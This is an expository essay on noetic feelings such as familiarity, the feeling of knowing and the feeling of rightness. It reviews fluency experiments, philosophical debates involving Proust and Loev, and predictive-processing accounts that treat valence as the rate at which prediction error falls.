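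Recent evidence casts doubt on whether legibility affects judgments of truth. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true any more often. After combining their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. The evidence that repetition affects belief is therefore much stronger than the evidence that ease of reading does.

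Another claim about legibility has held up less well. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues proposed that difficulty reading a problem makes people distrust their first answer and reason more carefully. They gave 40 Princeton students three problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Of the students who read the problems in clear type, 90 percent made at least one mistake, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in hard-to-read type.

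In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. They found that hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slowed people slightly, but there was little evidence that they used the extra time to reason more carefully.

Ease can be a misleading guide to learning because difficulty sometimes helps memory. When experimenters made some words harder to perceive, people predicted that they would recall those words less well than clearly visible ones, but they recalled them better.

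### Ease that exceeds expectation

A close friend's face is easy to recognize, but seeing it at home doesn't usually produce a strong feeling of familiarity. Whittlesea and L. D. Williams contrast this with meeting a clerk from your local grocery store at a bus stop. You expect strangers there, so the ease of processing the clerk's face is unexpected, and it gives you a strong feeling that you know this person from somewhere.

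Their explanation, the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis (restated in Whittlesea and Williams, 2001), is that people continually compare how their processing is going with how they could expect it to go. When they notice a discrepancy, they look for a cause. If they attribute the discrepancy to past experience, they have a feeling of familiarity.

The hypothesis came from experiments with invented words. In 1998 Whittlesea and Williams gave people a recognition test that included real words and easily pronounced nonwords, such as "hension". People pronounced the real words faster but more often claimed, wrongly, to have seen the pronounceable nonwords earlier in the experiment. If ease alone produced familiarity, people should have made this mistake more often with the real words. Whittlesea and Williams argued that readers expect a real word to be easy but are surprised by the ease of "hension"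 because the word turns out to have no meaning.

Whittlesea and Williams (2000), in *The source of feelings of familiarity*, found that context can remove a feeling of familiarity. Items that seemed strongly familiar on their own seemed new when they appeared in a context that rhymed with them or fitted their meaning. A rhyme should make an item easier to process, so this result is hard to explain if familiarity depends only on how easily an item is processed. It makes sense if a rhyme also leads readers to expect that ease, or gives them another explanation for it.

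This evidence concerns familiarity, and it is less clear whether discrepancy affects belief. A 2008 study by Jochim Hansen and colleagues suggested that people believe a clearly printed statement more when it follows statements that are hard to read. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate this finding too, but in both of their studies, unexpected changes in contrast had no effect on how true people judged the statements to be.

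### Learning that ease signals falsehood

If people trust ease because it has correlated with truth, they should stop trusting it when the correlation reverses. Unkelbach tested this by training participants on statements that were obviously true or false, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher". The true statements always appeared in faint print and the false ones in clear print. Participants judged each statement and then learned whether they were right.

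Next, without feedback, they judged statements that few people could be sure about, such as whether Methuselah was Noah's grandfather. They were now more likely to judge a statement true if it was in faint print. The invented percentages would lead one to expect this, since ease had become evidence of falsehood. *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (Unkelbach, 2006) had reported that similar training reversed judgments about memory, so that people took ease as a sign that something was new.

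Another of Unkelbach's 2007 experiments suggests that participants had learned something about ease in general, and not just that faint print means "true". After training with faint and clear print, participants judged repeated and new statements. They took novelty as a sign of truth, although repetition had played no part in their training.

In later experiments by other psychologists, the lesson did not always carry over. Some participants trained with faint and clear print, as in Unkelbach's study, and then judged statements that varied in both print and repetition. They believed the faint statements more than the clear ones but still believed the repeated statements more than the new ones. Others trained with repeated false statements and new true ones, but once the feedback stopped, they again tended to believe statements they had read before.

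A short training session may not be enough to overcome a lifetime of experience in which repeated statements were usually true. Participants may also have learned to give the opposite response only in a particular setting, while still associating ease with truth.

### One feeling of ease or many

When Jacoby and colleagues played sentences against background noise, people judged the noise softer if they had heard the sentence before. The familiar sentence was easier to make out, and people attributed this ease to softer noise. In other experiments, people took ease of processing as a sign that something was famous, true or familiar. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether these effects depend on one feeling or several.

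According to two-factor theories, people have a single raw feeling of ease and interpret it in light of their goals and beliefs about the situation. Colleen Kelley and Jacoby defended such a view in 1998. It resembles Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's theory of emotion, in which a person feels general arousal and experiences it as anger or joy depending on what she believes caused it. Some two-factor theorists add that people rely on a naive theory of their own minds, roughly that a feeling is about whatever they are doing at the time.

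A 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues seems to fit this view. People who recalled many occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only a few, presumably because finding many examples was difficult. When the experimenters led people to believe that background music was causing the difficulty, those who recalled many examples rated themselves as more assertive instead. Believing this changed their judgment, but the result does not show that recall felt any easier.

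In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl conclude that repetition automatically makes processing easier, but that people do not automatically interpret or use the experience of ease. They base this partly on an experiment in which people changed their interpretation of ease when its correlation with truth changed.

In *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, Proust (2015) rejects two-factor theories. She uses "fluency" for a type of feeling with shared facial signs, but thinks people only ever have more specific feelings of this type, each belonging to a particular task. For example, a feeling of knowing before recall and a feeling of being right afterwards may both depend on ease. But the first concerns whether to search and the second whether to accept the result, and Proust thinks this difference is part of the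 feelings themselves rather than something a person adds by interpreting them.

In Proust's view, a belief can stop a feeling from guiding action but cannot change the feeling. She compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. On this view, the people in Schwarz's experiment would still have felt the difficulty but would no longer have used it to judge how assertive they were. Proust accepts that long experience can change which cues produce a feeling, because such learning doesn't require a theory about one's mind.

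One of her arguments is that monkeys and young children also use ease to evaluate their thinking, though they have no theory of how feelings relate to mental activity. If that is right, such a theory can't be necessary. But a two-factor theorist could reply that human adults interpret their feelings even if monkeys do not. The argument also assumes a disputed interpretation of the animal experiments.

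Both a two-factor theorist and Proust can explain Unkelbach's reversal. The two-factor theorist can say that participants gave the same raw feeling a new meaning, while Proust can say that they learned a new association. As Unkelbach and colleagues point out, the theory that people learn to use ease as a cue does not specify whether they use it automatically or deliberately.

The evidence on transfer is also mixed. If all ease produced the same raw feeling, people who had learned to distrust it should distrust it whatever its source. They did so when Unkelbach tested them with repeated statements. But Justin Olds and Deanne Westerman found in 2012 that people who had learned to reverse their use of ease when recognizing items did not reverse it when judging how often they had seen them. This fits Proust's view that different tasks involve different feelings, but people might instead have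 had the same feeling in both tasks and learned a new response to it in only one.

### Anagrams under time pressure

Nussinson and Koriat (2008), in *Correcting experience-based judgments*, tested more directly whether a feeling survives when a person corrects the judgment based on it. Forty-eight students read 44 five-letter words, then tried to solve a series of anagrams and rated how difficult each would be for other students. Half of the anagrams had solutions among the words they had read, and the students solved these in about 2.5 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the rest. Other students would not have read the words, so this advantage should not have affected the ratings.

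Half the students did not know about the connection between the words and the anagrams. The experimenters explained it to the other half and told them to avoid being biased by it. After solving each anagram, these informed students also said whether its solution was "old" (a word they had read earlier) or "new".

On a difficulty scale from 1 to 255, the uninformed students rated anagrams whose solutions they had read at 95 on average and the others at 112. The informed students rated anagrams they called "old" at 114 on average and those they called "new" at 118, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nussinson and Koriat concluded that the informed students had corrected for the bias.

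After each rating, students solved a second anagram that was about as hard as the first, but without having read its solution. They then had to decide quickly which of the two would be harder for other students. They chose the first anagram 40 percent of the time if they had read its solution (or, in the informed group, thought they had) and 47 percent of the time otherwise. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the bias returned when the informed students had little time to correct it.

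The evidence for the initial correction is weaker than it appears from the averages. The informed students recognized 71 percent of the solutions they had read and wrongly called 22 percent of the others "old". Suppose they had made no correction and had rated the anagrams exactly as the uninformed students did. Sorting the anagrams by whether students called the solutions "old" would still have reduced the difference in ratings from 17 points to about 8, if recognition mistakes were unrelated to difficulty. The observed difference was 4. When Nussinson and Koriat sorted the anagrams by whether students had actually read the solutions, they found no significant difference in bias between the groups.

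Other evidence suggests that the informed students did make some correction. Their ratings depended less on how long they had taken to solve an anagram, and they reported relying less on solution time. In an earlier study, Kelley and Jacoby also found a correction when they sorted anagrams by whether people had actually read the solutions.

Proust cites the anagram study as evidence that beliefs do not change feelings. She says the participants rated the anagrams, learned about the bias and then rated them again, but the informed students were a separate group who knew about the bias before they rated any anagrams. This helps her case in one respect, because knowing about the bias in advance did not stop it from affecting their quick choices.

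Nussinson and Koriat also think that the feeling itself remained biased. If students had attributed the ease to having read the solution, they should have felt that the solution was familiar rather than that the anagram was easy, and their later choices should not have been biased. A two-factor theorist could reply that people interpret ease anew for each judgment. Under time pressure, they might fall back on the usual interpretation, that an anagram they solved easily is an easy one.

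The choices are also indirect evidence of what students felt. Students could have chosen by remembering which anagram they had solved faster, without still feeling that it was easy. Even if the feeling did persist, the study does not support Proust's further claim that each task has its own feeling, because a single feeling of ease could have influenced both the ratings and the quick choices.

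## Pleasantness, unpleasantness and the push to act

A feeling of knowing indicates that a search of memory is likely to succeed, but this information alone does not make anyone search. A driver can see that the tank is nearly empty and drive on. Proust holds that the evaluation and the push to act belong to a single state. She cannot rely on the common philosophical view that people act on information by combining it with something they want, because a creature without concepts of its own mind cannot reason from "I probably know this" to "so I should keep trying".

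### The parts of a feeling

The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an animal's surroundings offer it, such as a branch where a bird can land. Proust uses the term for a creature's own appraisal of an opportunity as good or bad. A cognitive affordance is an opportunity for a mental action, such as remembering.

She writes the structure of a feeling as a list of slots. The table shows their values for the woman trying to recall an actor's name; the number for intensity is invented.

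| Slot | What it holds | Value early in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The kind of opportunity | Remembering this name |
| Place | Where the opportunity is | Empty |
| Time | When it is available | Now or soon |
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant it is | Positive |
| Intensity | How strong it is, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Motivation | What to do, and how strong the push is | Keep searching, strongly |

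The place slot is empty because the woman has nothing to walk towards. Proust would fill it in for someone trying to concentrate in a noisy room, who might do better elsewhere. If a minute passes and nothing more comes to mind, the valence may turn negative and the last slot may change to giving up. The strength of the push also depends on things outside the feeling, such as the woman's tiredness and mood.

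Proust thinks that bodily changes convey the valence and intensity of noetic feelings. When processing is easy, the muscles used in smiling become slightly more active, and when it is hard, the muscles used in frowning do. In tip-of-the-tongue states, she also counts activity in the tongue among these changes.

The structure includes a slot for motivation by definition, so it is not evidence that noetic feelings motivate people to act. But it implies that these feelings are pleasant or unpleasant and that their pleasantness affects what people do, and psychologists can test both claims.

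### Smiling and frowning muscles

Electrodes on the skin can record activity in facial muscles even when the face does not visibly move. Psychologists use activity in the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, as a sign of pleasure, and activity in the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together, as a sign of displeasure. Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at ease puts a smile on the face*, used these recordings to test whether ease of processing is pleasant.

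In their first study, 16 students looked at 20 drawings of ordinary things, such as a horse and an airplane. Before each drawing, an outline appeared for about 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. Half the outlines matched the drawing that followed, and a matching outline makes a drawing easier to recognize. In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for 300 to 900 milliseconds, on the assumption that a longer look makes processing easier. None of them noticed that the times varied.

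Winkielman and Cacioppo were arguing against two-factor theories, according to which ease is neutral until people interpret it. If those theories were right, ease should have made students report stronger reactions of whichever kind the experimenters asked about, positive or negative, and should not have affected their faces.

Eight students in the first study rated how positive their reaction to each drawing was, from 1 to 4. Their smiling muscles were more active and their average rating was higher after a matching outline than after one that did not match (2.46 compared with 2.19). The other eight rated how negative their reaction was, and ease had no significant effect on their ratings or muscle activity. In the second study, everyone used a scale from disliking to liking. The longer a drawing appeared, the more active the smiling muscles were and the more the students liked it.

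The muscle effect was significant only in the first moments after the drawing disappeared. In the second study, students gave their rating 15 seconds later, so they were probably not smiling in anticipation of a favourable answer.

The groups were small, however, and in the first study the effect appeared only in students who were looking for pleasant reactions in themselves. The second study partly addresses this concern, since its participants attended to both kinds of reaction. But looking at a drawing of a horse involves little cognitive work, and no participant reported a feeling of knowing or of being right.

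Neither study found any effect on the frowning muscle. Proust cites the paper as evidence that difficulty makes people frown and feels unpleasant, but Winkielman and Cacioppo found only that ease is pleasant. They had predicted this result because they thought pleasure and displeasure were separate systems, so a person could feel less pleasure without feeling displeasure.

A 2009 experiment by Sascha Topolinski and colleagues supports Proust better. They showed people sets of three words. Some sets, such as "salt, deep, foam", had a hidden connection (in this case, the sea), and others, such as "dream, ball, book", had none. Connected sets made the smiling muscle more active and the frowning muscle less active than unconnected sets did.

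### Whether noetic feelings are "cold"

Sabine Stepper and Fritz Strack argued in 1993 that noetic feelings such as effort, familiarity, surprise and the feeling of knowing are "cold", meaning that they have no fixed valence and do not feel particularly good or bad. Research on vocabulary seems to support this, since pleasantness is not central to the meaning of words such as "alert" and "confused".

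Their claim allows noetic feelings to be pleasant sometimes. A face in a crowd may seem familiar because it belongs to an old friend or to someone to whom one owes money. The feeling of familiarity might be the same in both cases, and the pleasure or dread might come from what one remembers next.

Loev (2022), in *Epistemic Feelings are Affective Experiences*, defends the opposite view. He takes felt valence to be the mark of affective experiences, which include pains and emotions. These experiences typically also involve arousal, a felt change in energy or excitement. Loev thinks noetic feelings have both features but are usually so mild that people overlook them when they examine their own experience.

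He illustrates a stronger case with a passage from a 1972 study by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson. It states that a seashore is better than a street, that birds seldom get too close and that rain soaks in very fast, but it never names its subject. Readers tend to find it confusing and slightly unpleasant. When they learn that it is about flying a kite, the passage suddenly makes sense, which feels good.

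Loev also relies on experiments in which people react to something they have not worked out. In one by Dries Trippas and colleagues, people rated how much they liked short arguments containing an invented word, "mips". They liked logically valid arguments more than invalid ones, although nobody had asked them to reason about the arguments.

These results show that pleasure accompanies success in some cognitive tasks, but the pleasure might be a by-product, as when someone is glad to have spotted a connection. Loev therefore turns to experiments that altered the pleasure. When researchers had people contract their smiling muscles, or flashed happy faces too briefly for them to notice, people were more likely to judge new items familiar. Similar methods made them more likely to judge that words were connected.

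Topolinski and Strack had people judge whether sets of three words were connected while music played in the background. They told some participants that the music would make the words easier to read, which did not affect how well they judged. They told others that the music might give them pleasant feelings, and this group did no better than chance. These participants had apparently been relying on a faint pleasure and stopped when they had another explanation for it. Loev concludes that this pleasure is conscious, since people could not attribute it to the music without feeling it, and that noetic feelings consist of such pleasure or displeasure.

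The last step does not follow. Even if people use pleasure as a sign that a face is familiar, the feeling of familiarity need not consist of pleasure, because a sign can be distinct from what it indicates, as wet streets are from rain.

Loev also infers from the music experiment that people do not feel ease itself, only the pleasure it causes. This is hard to reconcile with Schwarz and colleagues' assertiveness experiment, in which people who blamed music for the difficulty of recalling examples did change their judgments. Loev could reply that these people were discounting an unpleasant feeling that the difficulty had caused. But then the instructions in the two experiments must have affected people differently, and it is not obvious why.

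There is good evidence against Stepper and Strack on the sense that things fit together, and fairly good evidence on familiarity. The feeling of knowing was also on Stepper and Strack's list, but none of these experiments measured how pleasant it is. Proust accepts that such feelings are often nearly free of affect, and suggests that they become intense when progress is much faster or slower than expected.

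### The feeling of rightness and second thoughts

All these experiments concern what people judge or like. The best evidence for effects on effort comes from research on reasoning. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. *Instinct vs Reason*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes an intuition as having two aspects, the answer itself and this feeling.

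Valerie Thompson and colleagues study the feeling of rightness with a two-response task. Participants read a problem, give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. They can then take as long as they like to think again before giving a final answer. The experimenters record how long participants spend rethinking and whether they change their answers.

One experiment with 104 people used the selection task, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. People choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choices are A and 7, since only an A without a 3 would break the rule. But many people choose A and 3, the cards named in the rule.

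Participants decided about one card at a time. When their answers followed this habit of choosing the named cards, they responded faster, felt more strongly that they were right, and spent less time reconsidering. So the feeling discouraged them from reconsidering their mistaken choice of the 3 as well as their correct choice of the A.

In studies using this method, people who feel less sure of their first answer tend to rethink it for longer and change it more often. The feeling seems to depend partly on how quickly the answer comes. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) reports two experiments in which the speed of the first answer reliably predicted how right it felt.

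The idea that a weak feeling of rightness makes people think again because it is unpleasant combines three claims: that the feeling correlates with rethinking, that it causes rethinking, and that it does so through its unpleasantness.

The two-response task clearly supports a correlation between a weak feeling of confidence in the first answer and longer thought. It does not establish that the feeling causes the longer thought, because the experimenters measured the feeling instead of changing it. Something else, such as conflict between answers, might produce both. In another experiment, people felt less sure of their first answer to problems that pitted an intuitive answer against a logical or statistical one. If a second answer is already coming to mind, that answer may make a person think for longer, whether or not the first one feels wrong.

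Experiments that manipulate a cue come closer to establishing a cause. In the familiarity experiments, people spent longer on questions that seemed familiar, and more often tried to retrieve answers to arithmetic problems that seemed familiar. So the cues that produce a feeling of knowing also change behaviour, though they may affect the two separately rather than change behaviour through the feeling. In reasoning, the obvious manipulation, printing problems in hard-to-read type, has had little effect.

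The claim about valence has the least support. To test it, an experimenter would have to change how pleasant a feeling is without changing how likely success seems. Topolinski and Strack came close with their music, but they measured whether people judged words to be connected, not how hard people tried. One could adapt their method by telling people that music will make them feel uneasy while they search for a name. If unease normally makes people give up, those who blame the music for it should search longer.

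Even if valence drives effort, a pleasant feeling cannot always have the same effect. In Proust's example, a positive feeling during a memory search encourages the person to go on. In the two-response task, a strong feeling of rightness goes with stopping. Proust can explain this, since in her view the two feelings concern different opportunities. But then valence can indicate whether to go on or stop only if something else has determined what the opportunity is.

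### Unpleasant curiosity

Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue may find the state maddening and still be unable to leave it alone. Such curiosity is a harder problem for the view that good feelings attract and bad feelings repel, since an unpleasant feeling should make her drop the task. In 2017 Metcalfe, Schwartz and Paul Bloom reported that people who could not recall an answer were more curious to see it when they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. This too is a correlation, and an interesting question could cause both the curiosity and the tip-of-the-tongue state.

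The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1994 that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in what one knows. He compared it to hunger, which is unpleasant and draws a person towards food that she expects to relieve it. Likewise, a reader who stays up to finish a murder mystery may be uncomfortable not knowing who did it and look forward to finding out. Discomfort is not essential to curiosity, though, because some curiosity is enjoyable from the start, as when someone browses an atlas.

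Persistence is not always a sign of curiosity, either. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock, in *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, imagine a scholar who produces excellent research for money and fame without ever being curious. They also mention a similar real case. Frank Borman, who commanded the first mission to fly around the moon, said in an interview that exploring space did not interest him and that he had joined to help the United States win the space race. An experimenter who measured only how hard Borman worked could easily have concluded that he was curious.

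Because curiosity can be unpleasant, we can't predict what a noetic feeling will lead someone to do just from how good or bad it feels. We also need to know how promising the next step seems to them. A tip-of-the-tongue state can feel bad even though the next step seems promising. A hopelessly obscure textbook may feel bad to read and offer no promising next step, so the reader shuts it.

Proust's structure has one slot for valence, which she uses for both how pleasant the feeling is and whether the opportunity is good. But she also mentions that hunger makes an animal approach food, so she recognizes that the two can differ. She could add a slot for the expected result. The push to keep searching would then come at least partly from the prospect of finding the word, and the unpleasantness of the present state would no longer count against continuing.

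Winkielman and Cacioppo's approach suggests that a curious person may feel pleasure and displeasure at once, if the two vary separately. On a single scale, the two would average out to a near-neutral rating. Some of the feelings that Stepper and Strack called cold might then be mixed instead.

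## The predictive-processing account: how fast error is shrinking

Someone trying to recall a word may feel worse as the search drags on, even though she is no further from the word than when she started. How a task feels seems to depend on progress as well as on how much of the task is left. Some theorists explain noetic feelings this way, using a general theory of the brain called predictive processing. If they are right, their account explains why these feelings are pleasant or unpleasant and why they affect effort, whereas Proust's list of slots only describes these features.

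According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its own input. Higher levels of the brain predict activity at lower levels, and whatever they fail to predict travels up as prediction error. The brain can reduce this error by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. For example, a person reaching for a glass predicts the sensations of the reach, and her arm moves because the movement removes the error. The brain also estimates each error's reliability, which theorists call its precision. A driver in fog, for instance, should give less weight to what she sees and more to her memory of the road.

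### Valence as a rate of change

In 1991 Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson proposed that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is improving. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, applied a similar idea to the predictive brain by defining valence in terms of free energy, a quantity the brain is supposed to keep low.

Free energy, F, is an upper limit on the surprise of an input. Surprise here is a technical term for −log p, where p is the probability that the brain's model gives to the input, so improbable inputs have high surprise. The brain can't usually calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of the input. F is the surprise plus a second term, which measures how far the brain's current guess about the causes is from the best conclusion its model allows. The second term is never negative, so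 F is never less than the surprise, and reducing F lowers the limit on surprise. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction error.

Joffily and Coricelli define valence as −dF/dt, the negative of the rate at which free energy changes. Valence is positive while free energy falls and negative while it rises. When free energy is constant, valence is neutral, even if free energy is high. A person could therefore be badly wrong about something and feel neutral, as long as her error stayed constant.

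They distinguish emotions with the same valence by the second derivative of free energy, which measures whether its change is speeding up or slowing down. When free energy is falling, they call the emotion hope if the fall is speeding up and happiness if it is slowing down. When free energy is rising, they call the emotion fear if the rise is speeding up and unhappiness if it is slowing down.

Joffily and Coricelli used a simulation to test whether such a signal is useful. An artificial agent had to estimate a slot machine's chance of paying out, which was 50 percent for 100 plays, then switched between 90 and 10 percent every 20 plays, then returned to 50 percent. An agent that did not use valence settled on an estimate of about 50 percent and missed the switches. An agent that learned faster when valence was negative and more slowly when it was positive followed them closely. So a learner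 could benefit from tracking how its errors change, but the simulation is not evidence that people feel pleasure when their errors shrink.

### Two memory searches

Suppose the woman who could not name the film's lead actor also tries to recall the director's name. The invented numbers below represent the error remaining in each search, which would reach zero if she found the name.

| | Actor: error left | Actor: fall | Director: error left | Director: fall |
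|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | | 10 | |
| After step 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| After step 3 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |

Joffily and Coricelli define the valence at each step as the size of the fall in error, so both searches remain pleasant throughout. The falls get smaller in the search for the actor, which makes her happy in their terms, and larger in the search for the director, which makes her hopeful. But the search for the actor has almost stalled with most of the error left, which most people would find frustrating.

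To explain the frustration, the theory needs an expected rate of progress. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, hold that it feels good when error shrinks faster than expected and bad when it shrinks more slowly. Suppose the first step leads the woman to expect a fall of 1 at each step. The later falls in the search for the actor are then 0.5 and 0.8 below what she expected, and those in the search for the director are 1 and 2 above it. Because both searches start the same way, she expects the same progress from each, so the slower one later disappoints her and the faster one pleases her.

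Kiverstein and colleagues present this comparison as part of the earlier proposals, but Joffily and Coricelli's equation contains no expected rate. Proust does make the comparison. In *The Extension of the Indicator-Function of Feelings*, Pliushch suggests developing Proust's idea within predictive processing.

The theory's predictions also depend on how quickly expectations adjust. If the woman always expected the next fall to equal the last one, the falls in the search for the actor would be 0.5 and then only 0.3 smaller than she expected. Her frustration would ease even though the search was going worse than ever. This may sometimes happen, as when people become resigned to failure, but a theorist who can choose the speed of adjustment after the fact can explain almost any pattern of feelings.

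### From cues to a feeling that guides action

In *Epistemic Feelings* (2020), Dietrich, Fields and colleagues listed the role of noetic feelings in predictive processing as an open question. Fernández Velasco and Loev proposed an answer in 2024 and illustrated it with someone who can't recall the capital of Nepal but feels that she knows it.

On this account, the feeling starts with cues, which include bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, features of the question, and how error has been changing so far. The brain uses these cues to predict how error will change as the search continues. The expected rate of reduction determines the feeling's valence, so the feeling is pleasant if the brain expects error to fall and unpleasant if it expects error to rise.

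Fernández Velasco and Loev also call the feeling a set of action policies, because it makes some actions more likely than others. The person may picture Nepal on a map, run through the capitals of nearby countries or look the answer up. Her heart rate may change too. These actions alter the cues, so the brain makes a new prediction and the feeling changes.

The account uses the expected rate of error reduction rather than the actual rate because, in predictive processing, conscious experience normally consists of predictions, not errors. If noetic feelings are conscious, their pleasantness must therefore be a prediction too. This argument will persuade only those who accept that theory of consciousness.

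The predictive-processing account would explain how a single state can both evaluate a search and motivate someone to continue it. On this account, recalling a name works much like reaching for a glass. The brain predicts that it will retrieve the name and gives more weight to the processes that would make this prediction come true. A person can therefore keep trying to remember without having any concept of knowledge.

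Fernández Velasco and Loev distinguish noetic feelings from other feelings by the process whose error the brain is predicting. The expected rate of error reduction is not enough to distinguish them, since they also use it to explain the fear of a bear in the forest, which leads the brain to expect rising error. In noetic feelings the process is cognitive, and they suggest, following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that a process is cognitive when the brain is predicting itself. They call this suggestion speculative. Without it, their account explains why a feeling of knowing is pleasant but not why it concerns the person's own memory.

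Fernández Velasco and Loev also disagree with Proust about whether interpretation can change a feeling. In a 2010 experiment by Bridgid Finn, people were less confident about what they had learned when asked about forgetting rather than remembering. Fernández Velasco and Loev think that attending to forgetting gives more weight to signs of it, which produces a different feeling. Proust could reply that the wording changed only people's judgments. Finn's finding concerns how confident people said they were, so it is compatible with both explanations.

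### Curiosity and the dark room

One objection to the idea that the brain tries to avoid error is that we should then all want to live in a dark, empty room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that a person in such a room would soon be hungry and thirsty, and the body does not expect to be in those states. Kiverstein and colleagues accept this answer but point out that it does not explain curiosity. People enjoy visiting foreign countries and playing games, even though both expose them to more error than they would meet at home.

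According to the predictive-processing account, people enjoy reducing prediction error faster than expected, which is possible only where there is error to reduce. A symphony can bore a listener because it holds no surprises or because it is too complex to follow, and in both cases she is learning nothing. Music slightly beyond her should be more enjoyable, but only until she has learned its patterns.

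The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan used a similar principle to build robots that explore wherever their predictions are improving fastest. The robots move from simple skills to harder ones without being told to. Kiverstein and colleagues also cite a study in which infants looked longest at moderately complex things. This fits the theory, but infants may prefer such things without tracking how fast they are learning. Looking time is also weak evidence of enjoyment.

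Kiverstein and colleagues focus mainly on how well a creature is coping overall with its surroundings. Fernández Velasco and Loev apply the idea to particular processes, such as the search for one name, which suits noetic feelings better. For example, a contestant who is easily winning a quiz can still be frustrated by a single question.

The two accounts also differ about what has valence. Kiverstein and colleagues attribute it to opportunities for action in the environment, such as an apple that looks enticing to a hungry person. Fernández Velasco and Loev treat it as a quality of the experience. The first view makes it harder to explain how someone can find a tip-of-the-tongue state unpleasant and still feel drawn to keep searching for the word.

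### Stalled searches and sudden insight

Fernández Velasco and Loev regard the feeling of knowing as pleasant and the tip-of-the-tongue state as unpleasant. They say that when a search goes on too long, success starts to seem less likely and the expected rate of error reduction falls. The feeling of knowing then fades and may turn into a tip-of-the-tongue state.

But someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state feels that the word is about to come, so she should expect a large and rapid drop in error, and on their account this expectation should be pleasant. The account has a problem even if she expects little progress. In the search for the actor's name, error was still falling slightly after three steps. If the woman expected it to keep falling slightly, her feeling should be faintly pleasant, because they hold that valence is negative only when the expected rate of error reduction is negative.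 They could reply that each failure to produce the predicted name creates new error, but they would then need to explain why the word still seems so close.

A better reply may be that the feeling is mixed. Fernández Velasco and Loev allow the expected rate to differ between sources, and Joffily and Coricelli assign a separate valence to each level of the brain's model. Joffily and Coricelli's example is an old friend who has moved far away and suddenly appears at the door. The visit violates expectations about where the friend is, which is unpleasant, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, which is pleasant. Similarly, progress in finding a word's sounds might be pleasant while failing to find the whole word is unpleasant.

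Theorists could explain any feeling by choosing suitable levels after the fact. Joffily and Coricelli respond that a test must specify the model in advance. Fernández Velasco and Loev recommend that researchers develop such a model for each noetic feeling, but they do not provide one for the tip-of-the-tongue state.

Sudden insight seems easier to explain. Fernández Velasco and Loev use the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped," which works like the passage about the kite. The hint "parachute" removes a lot of error at once, which they say leads the brain to expect error to shrink quickly.

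It is unclear why the brain should expect error to fall further once the reader has understood the sentence. By their own account, the feeling of knowing disappears when someone recalls "Kathmandu" because no error is left to remove. They could reply that an insight is likely to lead to further discoveries, which is plausible for a scientific idea but less so for a sentence about a haystack. Joffily and Coricelli's theory explains this case more simply because it uses the actual rate of error reduction. They say that people enjoy a joke or a magic trick most when they understand it, which is when surprise drops.

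### What the account adds to fluency

Fernández Velasco and Loev reinterpret fluency as a sign of how fast error will shrink. When processing becomes easier, the brain can expect more success and so a higher rate of error reduction. This lets their account explain many of the findings about fluency, but it also means those findings do not favour it over a fluency account.

The predictive-processing account predicts that noetic feelings depend more on changes in performance than on its absolute level. For example, a reader who finds a text equally easy throughout should feel little pleasure, because her prediction error stays low without shrinking. A theory on which ease itself is pleasant predicts that she will enjoy the text. But Whittlesea and Williams had already held, without appealing to predictive processing, that familiarity depends on ease that differs from what a person expects.

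Fernández Velasco and Loev first present Hansen and colleagues' study of changes in print as a possible challenge to their account, since unexpectedly clear print is itself a prediction error and might feel bad. They then argue that the study supports their account, because the change leads the brain to expect more success. Aktepe and Heck failed to replicate the study, so it is weak support for either account.

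Fernández Velasco and Loev also make a prediction about drugs that goes further beyond fluency. They think that the brain signals precision partly through dopamine, so they predict that a drug such as haloperidol, which blocks some dopamine receptors, will weaken the links between feelings of knowing, actual performance and decisions about what to study again. In 2019 Clos, Bunzeck and Sommer reported that altering dopamine activity improved memory retrieval but impaired metacognition. This resembles the predicted weakening, but dopamine has many functions, so the result does not specifically support the claim that feelings track the rate of error reduction.

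### Whether the body is necessary

Several experiments suggest that bodily signals can influence noetic feelings. In 2005, Stephen Goldinger and Whitney Hansen gave people a recognition test and, on half the trials, vibrated their seats too weakly for them to notice. The vibration made people more likely to call an item "old", whether or not they had seen it before. In 2016, Chris Fiacconi and colleagues timed the appearance of faces to people's heartbeats. People were more likely to call a face "old" if it appeared as the heart contracted, when signals from the heart to the brain are strongest, than if it appeared between contractions. The effect occurred only when they found a face familiar without remembering where they had seen it.

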